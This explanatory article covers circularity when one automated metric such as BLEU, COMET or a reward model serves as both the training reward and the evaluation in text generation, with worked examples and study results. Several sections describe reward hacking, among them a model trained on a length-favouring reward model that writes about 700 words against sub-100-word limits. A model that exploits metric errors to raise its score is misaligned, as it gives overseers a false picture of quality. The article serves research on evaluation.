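# Using one automated quality metric as both training reward and evaluation in text generation

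## Metrics, rewards and how an evaluation becomes circular

Text generation programs write text, such as translations, paraphrases, article summaries and replies in a conversation. Paying people to judge whether a new version of a program writes better than the old one is slow and expensive, so developers use automated quality metrics for most day-to-day checks. Here, a metric is a program that scores the quality of a generated text without a human reading it.

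A metric can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If a team trains a translation model on a metric and then reports the same metric as evidence of improvement, the evaluation is circular, because it measures progress with the score that training pushed up. Researchers disagree about how strong this evidence is. The answer depends on how the metric scores a text and how training uses that score.

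### How metrics score a text

The simplest metrics count shared words. BLEU, a metric for machine translation, compares the output with one or more professional translations, called references. As described in *Machine Translation Evaluation* (Papineni, 2002), BLEU counts the runs of one to four words that the output shares with the references, turns the counts into precisions (the fraction of the output's runs that also occur in a reference), averages them, and multiplies the result by a penalty if the output is shorter than the references. Papineni likened the penalty to a cheating detector, since without it a system could score well by printing only a few safe words. An output identical to a reference scores 1, and one that shares no words with any reference scores 0, even if it is a good translation.

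In Papineni's tests, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.99 for Chinese-to-English translation and 0.98 for Arabic-to-English. But the metric was new, so presumably nobody had yet tuned a system to it.

*ROUGE* (2004) applied the same idea to summaries, counting the word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with human-written ones. A later related metric, chrF++, mostly compares sequences of characters, which suits languages whose words take many endings.

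Word-overlap metrics give no credit for synonyms. Embedding metrics address this by comparing numerical approximations of meaning. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses a neural language model to turn each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, then measures how similar the output's tokens are to the reference's. On the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, it agreed with human judgements better than earlier metrics did and was more reliable for choosing between models.

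A learned metric takes its standard of quality more directly from people, because it is a neural network trained to predict the ratings they gave to texts. BLEURT, COMET and XCOMET are common examples in translation research. Many learned metrics are reference-based, meaning they compare the output with a human-written answer. Others are reference-free and use only the input and the output. Translation researchers call this quality estimation, and CometKiwi is a common example. Reference-free metrics are convenient as rewards because a developer can train on any text without first paying for a human translation of it.

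Finally, a developer can use an LLM judge, which means giving a general-purpose large language model instructions much like those a human rater would get and asking it to score a text or pick the better of two.

Learned metrics and LLM judges closely resemble the reward models that AI companies use to train chatbots, which are neural networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that metrics and reward models do the same job under different names, since both score generated text. The two research communities rarely cite each other (cross-citations are fewer than 10% of the total), but tools move between them easily. BLEURT appeared as a metric in 2020, went through a public comparison of translation metrics, and by 2021 was being tested as a reward by other researchers. Gehrmann also ran CometKiwi, a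 small metric from 2022, on a benchmark for reward models. On hard English-to-Chinese pairs, it chose the translation that people had rated higher 86% of the time, against 80% for OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. On Chinese-to-English, CometKiwi scored 59% and GPT-4o 77%.

Each of these scores estimates quality with some error, and that error matters much more once a training algorithm starts to optimize the score.

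### How training raises the score

A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text $y$ for an input $x$, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy and adjusts $\theta$ to increase the average reward $r(x,y)$ of the texts the model produces.

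There is an obstacle. Most machine learning works by calculating how a small change in each parameter would change the final score. A metric such as BLEU returns one number for a finished text, and there is no smooth path from that number back through the discrete choice of words. Policy-gradient methods get around this by trial and error:

1. Sample a text from the policy.
2. Score it with the metric.
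3. Subtract a baseline, which is roughly the score one would have expected.
4. Change the parameters to raise the log-probability of the text if it beat the baseline, and to lower it if it fell short, in proportion to the difference.

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, puts this into one formula. In the version that Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) use in *Back to Basics*, with $b$ for the baseline, the direction in which to move the parameters is

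$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $J$ is the average reward. The derivation is short, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) sets it out step by step. The average reward is a sum over all possible texts of probability times reward. Only the probability depends on the parameters, so only the probability needs differentiating. An identity from calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, then turns the result back into an average over texts that the policy itself produces, and a developer can estimate an average by sampling. At no point does anyone have to differentiate the metric. Any program that returns a number will do, which is why researchers could use word-overlap counts, neural networks and LLM judges as rewards with the same algorithm.

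The baseline makes the estimate of the update much less noisy without changing its average direction. Without a baseline, a metric that runs from 0 to 100 would raise the probability of every sampled text, good or bad, and learning would depend on small differences between large increases. A running average of past rewards is a simple baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues improve on this by sampling several texts for the same input and comparing each text's score with the average score of the others. They also treat the whole text as a single action, since the metric scores only the finished text. Every token in a high-scoring text therefore gets the same credit, including tokens that did not affect the score.

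Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, builds on the same comparison and is common in recent work. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematics problems. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops that network. For each input it samples a group of outputs, scores them all, and gives output $i$ the advantage

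$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the output's own score, $\mu$ the mean score of its group and $\sigma$ the group's standard deviation.

Suppose four candidate translations of one sentence score 40, 44, 46 and 50. Their mean is 45 and their standard deviation is about 3.6, so their advantages are roughly −1.39, −0.28, 0.28 and 1.39. Training makes the last translation more likely and the first less likely, and changes the probabilities of the other two only slightly. The full algorithm also limits the size of each step and adds a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from the starting model's.

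*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages to inputs whose outputs all score nearly alike. If the four translations had scored 44.5, 44.9, 45.1 and 45.5, their advantages would be exactly the same as before. GRPO therefore acts as strongly on a one-point spread, which can easily lie within a metric's margin of error, as on a ten-point spread.

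Neither formula includes a term for the quality of the text. The updates depend on $r$ alone, so training reinforces a text that the metric overrates as strongly as a good text with the same score.

### What makes an evaluation circular

An evaluation is circular when the score that judges a system also shaped its training, the choice of which saved version to release, or the choice of its outputs. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, a study of machine translation, call the underlying problem metric interference: the use of the same or related metrics for both tuning and evaluation. They write an ordinary evaluation as

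$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}(x,\, h(x),\, r)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the metric, $x$ the input, $h(x)$ the model's output and $r$ the reference (not the reward, in this formula). The estimated quality $\hat{q}$ is whatever the metric returns for those three. Under interference the formula becomes

$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}(x,\, h(x; \mathcal{M}'),\, r)$$

The output now depends on $\mathcal{M}'$, which is either $\mathcal{M}$ itself or a metric with similar errors. In the simplest case, $\mathcal{M}$ scores outputs that depend on $\mathcal{M}$. Pombal and colleagues call $\mathcal{M}'$ the interfering metric.

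A metric can influence a system at several points in its development. The most obvious is the reward, where the metric affects every update to the model. A less visible one is data filtering, in which developers score a large pool of training examples and keep the best. Pombal and colleagues, for instance, trained small translation models on the 80,000 examples that a given metric scored highest in a pool of 10 million. Such a model never receives a reward, but it learns from text with the features that the metric scores highly.

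Checkpoint selection is even easier to overlook. During a long training run, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals and keep the one with the highest score on a validation set. If they report the same metric in the final results, they have selected the model for a high score on that metric, even if they didn't use it in training.

The last route leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Instead, the system can produce many candidate outputs at test time and show the user only the one that scores best. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a widespread form of this in translation, the system samples several outputs and keeps the one that a metric scores as closest to the others. Pombal and colleagues call this direct interference, and they call influence through the model's parameters indirect interference. They expected direct interference to distort scores more,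 and found that MBR decoding distorted them more than data filtering. They did not compare MBR decoding with reinforcement learning, which is also indirect but can optimize the score far more strongly than one round of filtering.

Circularity also comes in degrees, and at one extreme the reward and the evaluation use the same metric. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026) is a recent example. The model translates an English sentence into a language such as Wolof or Central Aymara and then back into English, and GRPO rewards it for the chrF++ similarity between the original English and the reconstruction. The paper also reports its main results in chrF++, with the average over six languages rising from 34.91 to 36.49 for the smaller of its two models.

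The evaluation here is less circular than it first appears, because the reward compares two English sentences while the evaluation compares the Wolof translation with a human reference that training never used. Attia and Fikri also ran two checks that didn't use chrF++. The translations were more probable under a separate language model in five of the six languages, and the COMET score for Russian rose from 0.84 to 0.86. They also conclude that chrF++ is a better training signal than BLEU, because training with chrF++ raised scores by an average of 2.47 points, compared with 1.60 for BLEU. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker because both gains were measured in chrF++, one of the two rewards being compared.

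The reward metric and the evaluation metric can also be different but share a component. XCOMET and MetricX, a family of learned metrics from Google, can each score a translation with or without a reference. *Mending the Holes* (2026), a study of reward hacking in translation, notes that both metrics are trained for the two modes together, with the translation and the reference fed into one network as a single input. A team might use the reference-free mode as its reward and report scores from the reference-based mode. A results table would list the two scores under different names even though much the same network produces both.

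The overlap is less direct when the two metrics are separate networks from the same family, with similar designs and training data. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses only one CometKiwi model to pick translations, then reports five other metrics and adds human ratings for English to Japanese. Even so, one of the five is XCOMET, which is related to CometKiwi. LLM judges raise the same problem, but their overlap is harder to identify. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) rewards a translation model using a purpose-trained LLM judge and scores the results with two other LLMs, GLM-5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. The judges come from different developers but were presumably trained on much of the same text, and how much error they share is unknown.

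A held-out metric is one that is not used in training, selection or decoding. It is not necessarily independent of the metric that was used.

### Keeping the best of 20

Suppose a model writes 20 candidate translations of a sentence. Each has an unobserved true quality $Q$ and a metric score $Q + e$, where $e$ is the metric's error. Suppose also that $Q$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The metric is then unbiased, and its correlation with quality is about 0.71, which would be respectable for a real metric on single sentences.

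Suppose we keep the candidate with the highest score. The largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.87. The score has variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41 and the winning score averages about 1.87 × 1.41 ≈ 2.64.

How good is the winner really? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for this kind of set-up. With both averages at zero, the expected quality of a text with score $s$ is

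$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid Q + e = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the winner's expected quality is about 1.32 and its expected error is also about 1.32. Selection did help, since a candidate picked at random would have an expected quality of 0, but the winner's score is on average twice the true gain. Each score had an expected error of zero before selection, but choosing the highest score favors texts with positive errors as well as high quality, so the winner is likely to have both.

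A worse metric can produce higher reported scores. If the metric's error has four times the variance of quality, the top-scoring output has an average score of about 4.18 but an average true quality of only 0.84. If the error has a quarter of the variance of quality, the averages are 2.09 and 1.67. Someone who chose between the two metrics by how much each one's own score improved would choose the worse one.

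The same arithmetic applies to degrees of circularity. If the variances are again equal and the team reports a second metric whose error is the same size as the first's, the winner's score on the second metric depends on the correlation between the two errors.

| Correlation between the two errors | Expected reported score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical metric) | 2.64 | 1.32 |
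| 0.5 (related metrics) | 1.98 | 1.32 |
| 0 (independent errors) | 1.32 | 1.32 |

Only the case in the bottom row gives a reliable figure. Pombal and colleagues observe that researchers who switch to a second metric usually assume, without saying so, that this case applies. They doubt that it does in translation, where most metrics have similar architectures and training data.

### Goodhart's law

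The gap between 2.64 and 1.32 is an instance of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people try to use it for control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In the example, the regularity is the correlation between score and quality, which is 0.71 over all candidates. If we repeat the exercise for many sentences and look only at the winners, the correlation drops to about 0.46. The metric is therefore a poorer guide to quality among the texts that the system would show to a user.

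Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law. The best-of-20 case is an example of the one they call regressional, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. They consider it the most basic of the four because it occurs with every inexact metric. It is also fairly mild. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that, for normal distributions, the correlation between metric and goal shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, while the goal itself can keep rising, a case the paper calls "benign".

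*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that, for other distributions of error, the correlation between metric and goal among the highest scores can approach zero or turn negative as the cutoff rises. In the worst case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. The outcome depends on how often the metric makes very large errors. If it occasionally overestimates a text's quality by a huge amount, hard enough selection will favor such texts, and they will make up most of the top scorers.

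Unlike the fixed model in the best-of-20 example, a policy trained with reinforcement learning changes after every update and draws its next samples from the new distribution. Over thousands of updates, it can arrive at texts that the original model would almost never have written. Manheim and Garrabrant call the resulting failure extremal. They illustrate it with a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for, so a relationship learned in ordinary weather breaks down in a storm. A learned metric may similarly become unreliable on texts unlike the ones people rated when its developers trained it.

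Gao and colleagues use their formula to argue that if normally distributed noise were the only problem, true quality would always rise with the score, though more slowly. In their experiments, true quality rose at first and then fell.

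## The case for training on the evaluation metric

In the mid-2010s, researchers trained neural networks to write by having them predict the next word of a human-written text, but compared the finished systems by their BLEU or ROUGE scores on whole outputs. The training did not use those scores. The first people to use metrics as rewards for neural text generators thought a system should instead be trained on the task it would be judged on.

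### The mismatch between training and evaluation

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, set out the argument in detail. The usual method, known as maximum likelihood or cross-entropy training, minimizes

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the $t$-th word of a human text. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each human word, given the human words before it.

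Ranzato and colleagues have two objections to training a model to predict the next word of human text. First, the model always continues correct human text during training, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. It hasn't been trained to recover from mistakes, so errors accumulate. They call this exposure bias. Second, the loss scores one word at a time, while BLEU and ROUGE score the whole output.

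An earlier method, Data as Demonstrator, dealt only with exposure bias. It sometimes feeds the model its own previous word during training, but the target is still the next word of the human text. Suppose the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk." The fifth word of the human sentence is "walk," so the model learns to write "walk" a second time. A reward for the finished sentence avoids this problem because it doesn't require a particular word at each position.

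REINFORCE can supply such a reward, but it works badly from a standing start. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, an untrained model almost never produces a sentence that scores well, so it has nothing to reinforce. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time. Their solution, MIXER, moves gradually from one kind of training to the other:

1. Train the model on next-word prediction for 20 to 25 passes through the data.
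2. For the next five passes, keep next-word prediction for all but the last two or three words of each text. Let the model write those words itself, and use REINFORCE to raise the BLEU or ROUGE score of the result.
3. Hand over another two or three words and train for five more passes. Repeat until the model writes the whole text and only the reward drives the training.

MIXER raised ROUGE-2 for news headlines from 13.01 to 16.22, BLEU for German-to-English translation from 17.74 to 20.73, and BLEU for image captions from 27.8 to 29.16. In each case the metric was also the training reward, and the paper reports no human ratings.

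It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from training on the metric. Data as Demonstrator, which addresses exposure bias without using BLEU, scored 20.12 in translation and achieved about four-fifths of MIXER's gain. In captioning it achieved only about a quarter of the gain, and in headline writing it did worse than ordinary training.

Ranzato and colleagues also scored the headline models on metrics the models had not been trained on. On BLEU, the model trained on BLEU scored 9.32, the ordinary model 8.16 and the model trained on ROUGE 5.80. The researchers take this as evidence that it is important to optimize the metric used at test time. But compared with the ordinary model, the model trained on ROUGE gained more than three points on ROUGE and lost more than two on BLEU, so at least one of the two scores must be misleading about whether the headlines improved.

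### Minimum risk training

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) applied the same reasoning to translation in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*. Developers had been tuning older statistical systems directly on evaluation metrics since 2003, but they generally had not done this with neural systems.

Minimum risk training starts with a loss $\Delta(y, y^{(s)})$, which measures how far a candidate translation $y$ is from the human translation $y^{(s)}$ of source sentence $x^{(s)}$. The negative of the candidate's BLEU score will do. The risk is the expected loss over everything the model might write:

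$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \; \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}(x^{(s)})} P(y \mid x^{(s)}; \theta)\, \Delta(y, y^{(s)})$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}(x^{(s)})$ is the set of all possible translations of the sentence. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimize the risk.

Shen and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence that has only three possible translations, with losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 favors the worst one, and its risk, or expected loss, is −0.50. If the probabilities change to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the risk falls to −0.83. The risk falls because probability has moved toward the translation that scores best on the metric, even though the model has learned nothing new about which words are likely in the target language.

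Minimizing this risk is the same as maximizing an average reward, with the sign reversed. The main difference from REINFORCE is in the sampling. MIXER scores one sampled text per update. Shen and colleagues draw up to 100 candidates for each sentence, add the human translation to the set, and rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1 within it:

$$Q(y \mid x^{(s)}; \theta, \alpha) = \frac{P(y \mid x^{(s)}; \theta)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x^{(s)}; \theta)^{\alpha}}$$

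The exponent $\alpha$ controls how sharply the distribution favors the most likely candidates. Its value of 0.005 makes the distribution much flatter, so unlikely candidates also affect the update.

The learning curves fit the mismatch argument. On Chinese-to-English validation data, BLEU peaked after about 20 hours of likelihood training and then dropped sharply. When Shen and colleagues switched the best saved version to minimum risk training, BLEU rose steeply for about 30 hours and then more slowly. Overfitting could also explain the drop, since a model that memorizes its training sentences will translate new ones worse.

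The largest gain on a Chinese-to-English test set was 7.20 BLEU points, from 33.73 to 40.93. The gains were much smaller for English to French (29.88 to 31.30) and English to German (16.45 to 18.02). Shen and colleagues suggest this is because Chinese is more distant from English and the Chinese data had four reference translations per sentence instead of one.

BLEU was both the reward and the main measure, but this study also included two other checks. Translation edit rate (TER), which estimates how much editing an output needs before it matches a reference, fell by up to 8.32 points, although training had not targeted it. Two people also compared 100 pairs of translations without knowing which model had produced each one. They preferred the BLEU-trained model's translation in 54% and 53% of cases, and the likelihood-trained model's in 22% and 25%. The sample is small, but the preference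 is clear, and it is much better evidence than a rise in BLEU.

Other metrics made worse rewards. Training on TER lowered BLEU slightly, from 30.48 to 30.14 on the validation data, and lowered NIST, a related metric, from 8.26 to 6.02. The model trained on TER also had a worse TER (53.83) than the model trained on BLEU (53.48), since lower is better. Shen and colleagues suspect that this happened because the training loss scored single sentences while the evaluation scored the whole test set.

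*Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) adopted the method to remove what it calls a "disconnect" between likelihood training and evaluation with BLEU. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) applied it to learned metrics.

### Self-critical training

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, simplified the reinforcement learning. MIXER trains a small extra predictor to supply the baseline for REINFORCE. Rennie and colleagues use the model's own greedy output, which is the caption it writes by taking the most probable word at every step. If $y$ is a sampled caption and $\hat{y}$ the greedy one, the update follows

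$$\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\hat{y})\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Training makes a sampled caption more likely only if it scores higher than the greedy caption, which is the one the model would have given a user. As the greedy caption improves, a sampled caption needs a higher score to be reinforced.

Their reward was CIDEr, a captioning metric that compares an output with several human captions and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. On the official test server for the MSCOCO image collection, their system scored 114.7, against a previous best of 104.9. That comparison includes the effects of a different network design and of combining four models. A cleaner test is to take one network and change only the training metric, which they also did. With next-word prediction alone, this network scored 90.9 in CIDEr, 28.6 in BLEU-4, 52.3 in ROUGE-L and 24.1 in METEOR. Training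 on each metric changed those scores as follows:

| Trained on | Change in CIDEr | Change in BLEU-4 | Change in ROUGE-L | Change in METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Every metric is highest for the model trained on it, which Rennie and colleagues call an expected result. The CIDEr row is the best evidence for their approach, because the three metrics that training did not use also rose. The four metrics are not independent, though, because they all compare the output with the same human captions, mostly by matching words. Training on METEOR lowered the other three scores below those of the ordinary model, even though METEOR gives credit for synonyms, which might seem to make it a better reward.

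No one rated these captions for quality, but Rennie and colleagues show what several systems produced for a photograph of a boat in an unusual place. Only one group of CIDEr-trained models described it correctly, as "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building." Another CIDEr-trained group, with a simpler design, produced "a statue of a man on a bike with a building." The same design without CIDEr training also got it wrong, but gave its caption a much lower probability per word. In this one example, training on the metric made the simpler design more confident, but its caption was still wrong.

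### The argument from validation

The mismatch argument shows at most that training should match evaluation. If the evaluation is poor, matching it will only make a system better at the wrong thing. Supporters therefore need a second argument, that a good metric can stand in for human judgment. People would be the ideal source of rewards, but reinforcement learning needs scores for a huge number of outputs. If a metric agrees with human ratings, a developer can use it in place of human raters at a fraction of the cost.

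Gehrmann sees BLEURT, which was validated as a metric and then used as a reward, as an example of a wider pattern. He also says that moving from metrics that match words to metrics that compare meaning greatly reduced reward hacking, because word-matching rewards had encouraged models to produce relevant words without fluent sentences.

Recent work has revived even the word-matching metrics. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked whether BLEU could replace a reward model in chatbot training. They first validated BLEU against human preferences, using about 900 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. In each comparison, the user had preferred one answer. They had strong language models write reference answers, then checked how often BLEU scored the user's preferred answer higher.

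With five references, BLEU agreed with users 74.2% of the time. Two reward models, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, agreed 76.7% and 77.6% of the time, respectively (the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger one). Always picking the longer answer gave 65.1% agreement. BLEU's agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72%, but one from a very small model gave only 60.9%, which is lower than always picking the longer answer.

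Chang and colleagues then trained three language models with GRPO on 5,000 instructions for which the starting model's answers had low BLEU scores. For comparison, they trained the same models with the smaller reward model as the reward. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the results on four benchmarks, so BLEU played no part in the evaluation. The average scores were:

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
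|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Next-word training, same number of steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward nearly matched training with the reward model for two of the three models and did slightly better for the third. Scoring an answer with BLEU was also up to 48 times faster. The comparison with random rewards rules out the possibility that GRPO would have helped whatever the reward.

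Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the Qwen2.5-7B models without knowing which model wrote which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%, so the second annotator preferred the answer from the model trained with a reward model in the remaining 47.5%. These results support little more than a claim of rough parity.

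These results are good evidence that a crude metric can be a useful reward, but weaker evidence for the mismatch argument. As the last row of the table shows, when Chang and colleagues gave next-word training on the same reference answers as many update steps as GRPO with BLEU, it did about as well on two models and clearly better on the third. They caution that no comparison between two such different methods is entirely fair. Still, if matching the training to a whole-output score were a large advantage in itself, we would expect to see it here.

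### Traditional metrics against preference-based rewards

A second study from the University of Maryland, where Chang also works, was less favorable to the older metrics. In an early draft of *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Liang, Li and colleagues hypothesized that rewards learned from human preferences would guide GRPO better than ROUGE or BERTScore. This follows from the argument from validation, since a metric whose scores match human judgments more closely should make a better reward.

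*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares four rewards on questions and instructions that call for long answers. Two are ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The third, GRM-llama-3B, is a reference-free reward model trained on 80,000 examples of human preferences. The fourth is the team's own PrefBERT, which is about one-twentieth the size of GRM-llama-3B and was trained on 19,000 rated answers. It compares an answer with a reference and predicts a rating from 1 to 5.

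Li and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with each reward. GPT-4 then rated the answers on the whole test set, and four of the authors rated answers to 150 of the prompts without knowing which model had written them.

| Reward | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
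| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRM-llama-3B | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

The PrefBERT row supports the hypothesis, since that model did well with both kinds of judge. Its lead in the human ratings looks small, but the published average of 3.36 must be wrong or come from different data, because it is lower than the model's score on each of the three datasets (3.5 to 3.6). The share of answers rated 4 or higher was 51% for PrefBERT, about 42% for ROUGE-L and 38% for the starting model, although the PrefBERT figure has the same inconsistency.

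GRM-llama-3B also learned from human preferences, and by GPT-4's ratings it was the best reward of the four. But the human raters rated the model trained on it well below the original model. By the 60th training step, the trained model was already writing answers of the maximum permitted length. Liang and colleagues report in the earlier draft that it failed every prompt that set a word limit, typically writing about 700 words when the limit was under 100.

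The two Maryland studies seem to conflict on simple metrics. Chang and colleagues found that BERTScore worked about as well as BLEU as a reward, but in Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4 rated the BERTScore-trained model below its starting point. The different starting models probably explain much of this. Chang and colleagues started from models with little or no training in following instructions, which could improve a lot by training on good reference answers. Li and colleagues started from a model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, and many of their references were casual answers from Reddit. Next-word training on those references cut the GPT-4 rating from 3.59 to 2.59, which suggests that the model's answers were already better than the references.

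### The premise that carries the argument

The argument from validation holds only if a correlation measured on ordinary outputs survives optimization, a premise its supporters rarely state. Chang and colleagues measured 74.2% agreement on answers that existing chatbots had written before anyone trained on this reward. Training then produces new answers, selected because BLEU scores them highly, and the 74.2% figure doesn't directly measure agreement on those.

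Chang and colleagues tested part of this link. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on references from five language models and compared how well each source agreed with human preferences with the quality of the resulting model. The correlation was 0.34, which they call moderately strong, but five data points are weak evidence of any relationship. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, agreed with users 69.5% of the time, only a few points below those from Claude. The model trained on Claude's references averaged 42.4 on the benchmarks, while the one trained on Gemini's averaged 34.6, almost the same as with no training.

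Answer length shows how the premise can fail. In the Chatbot Arena data, users preferred the longer of two answers 65.1% of the time, so a reward that favors length would look partly valid when tested on those answers. GRM-llama-3B's scores rose with length, and training on them increased the average answer from 194 words to 710. At that length, the human raters no longer considered longer answers better.

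## The cases for separate evaluation and for a repaired reward

If a metric can stop agreeing with human judgments once a system is trained to optimize it, a higher score on that metric is weak evidence that the system has improved. Some researchers therefore report a different metric from the one they trained on, some trust only human raters, and some try to build a reward whose errors the system cannot exploit during training.

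A little notation makes these positions easier to compare. If a metric's average score is true quality plus error, the gain that a team reports after training is

$$\Delta M = \Delta Q + \Delta e$$

where $\Delta Q$ is the change in average quality and $\Delta e$ the change in the metric's average error. A metric that is always two points too generous does no harm here, because its error is the same before and after training. But training on a metric raises the sum of the two terms, and it can do that by raising the error.

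### Reporting a different metric

The advice to report a second metric comes mostly from translation research. Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, did not train on a metric, but they used metrics to choose among as many as 200 candidate translations of each sentence. For comparison, they also ran the usual search for the translation that the model gives the highest probability. People then rated the results from 1 to 5, and in a second study annotators marked individual errors, which gave a score of up to 100. These are the English-to-Russian results:

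| How the system chose a translation | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU | Human rating | Score from marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability (baseline) | 0.536 | 0.695 | 23.9 | 3.62 | 79.8 |
| Highest score on COMET-QE | 0.621 | 0.713 | 20.3 | 3.25 | 76.3 |
| Weighted mix of metrics, tuned to raise COMET | 0.644 | 0.724 | 22.4 | 3.65 | 86.0 |
| MBR decoding with COMET | 0.624 | 0.709 | 23.7 | 3.66 | 83.7 |
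| Weighted mix, then MBR decoding | 0.674 | 0.724 | 23.2 | 3.72 | 86.8 |

COMET-QE is a reference-free version of COMET. Choosing translations by COMET-QE raised the COMET score well above the baseline, but people rated the translations lower. MBR decoding produced almost the same COMET score, but people rated its translations slightly above the baseline. On the three other datasets, choosing by COMET-QE also raised the COMET score and lowered the human rating, though in one case by only 0.01. Fernandes and colleagues call this metric overfitting and warn that it can happen when a team evaluates with the metric it optimized or a similar one.

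In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) recommend reporting at least two metrics of different types, such as CometKiwi and BLEURT, which, unlike CometKiwi, uses references and has a different architecture. They advise against evaluating with a metric already used for MBR decoding or for filtering training data. They also advise against using a metric built on the same language model as the translation system, because language models tend to score their own outputs too highly.

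A second metric is easy to run, and anyone can run it again on the same outputs. It doesn't have to be very accurate if its errors are independent of the first metric's. In the earlier example of keeping the best of 20 translations, the winners had an average true quality of 1.32 but scored 2.64 on the metric that picked them. Suppose the team reports a second metric with independent errors whose variance is four times that of quality. The winners still average 1.32 on it, and over 1,000 sentences the result would typically be off by about 0.07. If the second metric instead has a quarter of that error variance, but its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first metric's, the winners average 1.98, and a larger test set would not correct this overestimate.

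So the advice depends on the two metrics sharing nothing except their connection to human judgment, and Pombal and colleagues doubt that this is true in translation.

The results in the table partly support their doubt. BLEURT is a separate network from COMET-QE, yet it also rose when COMET-QE chose the translations, so a team evaluating with BLEURT would have reported an improvement. BLEU fell, which correctly indicated a problem, but it also fell for the other three methods, which did better than the baseline on both human measures.

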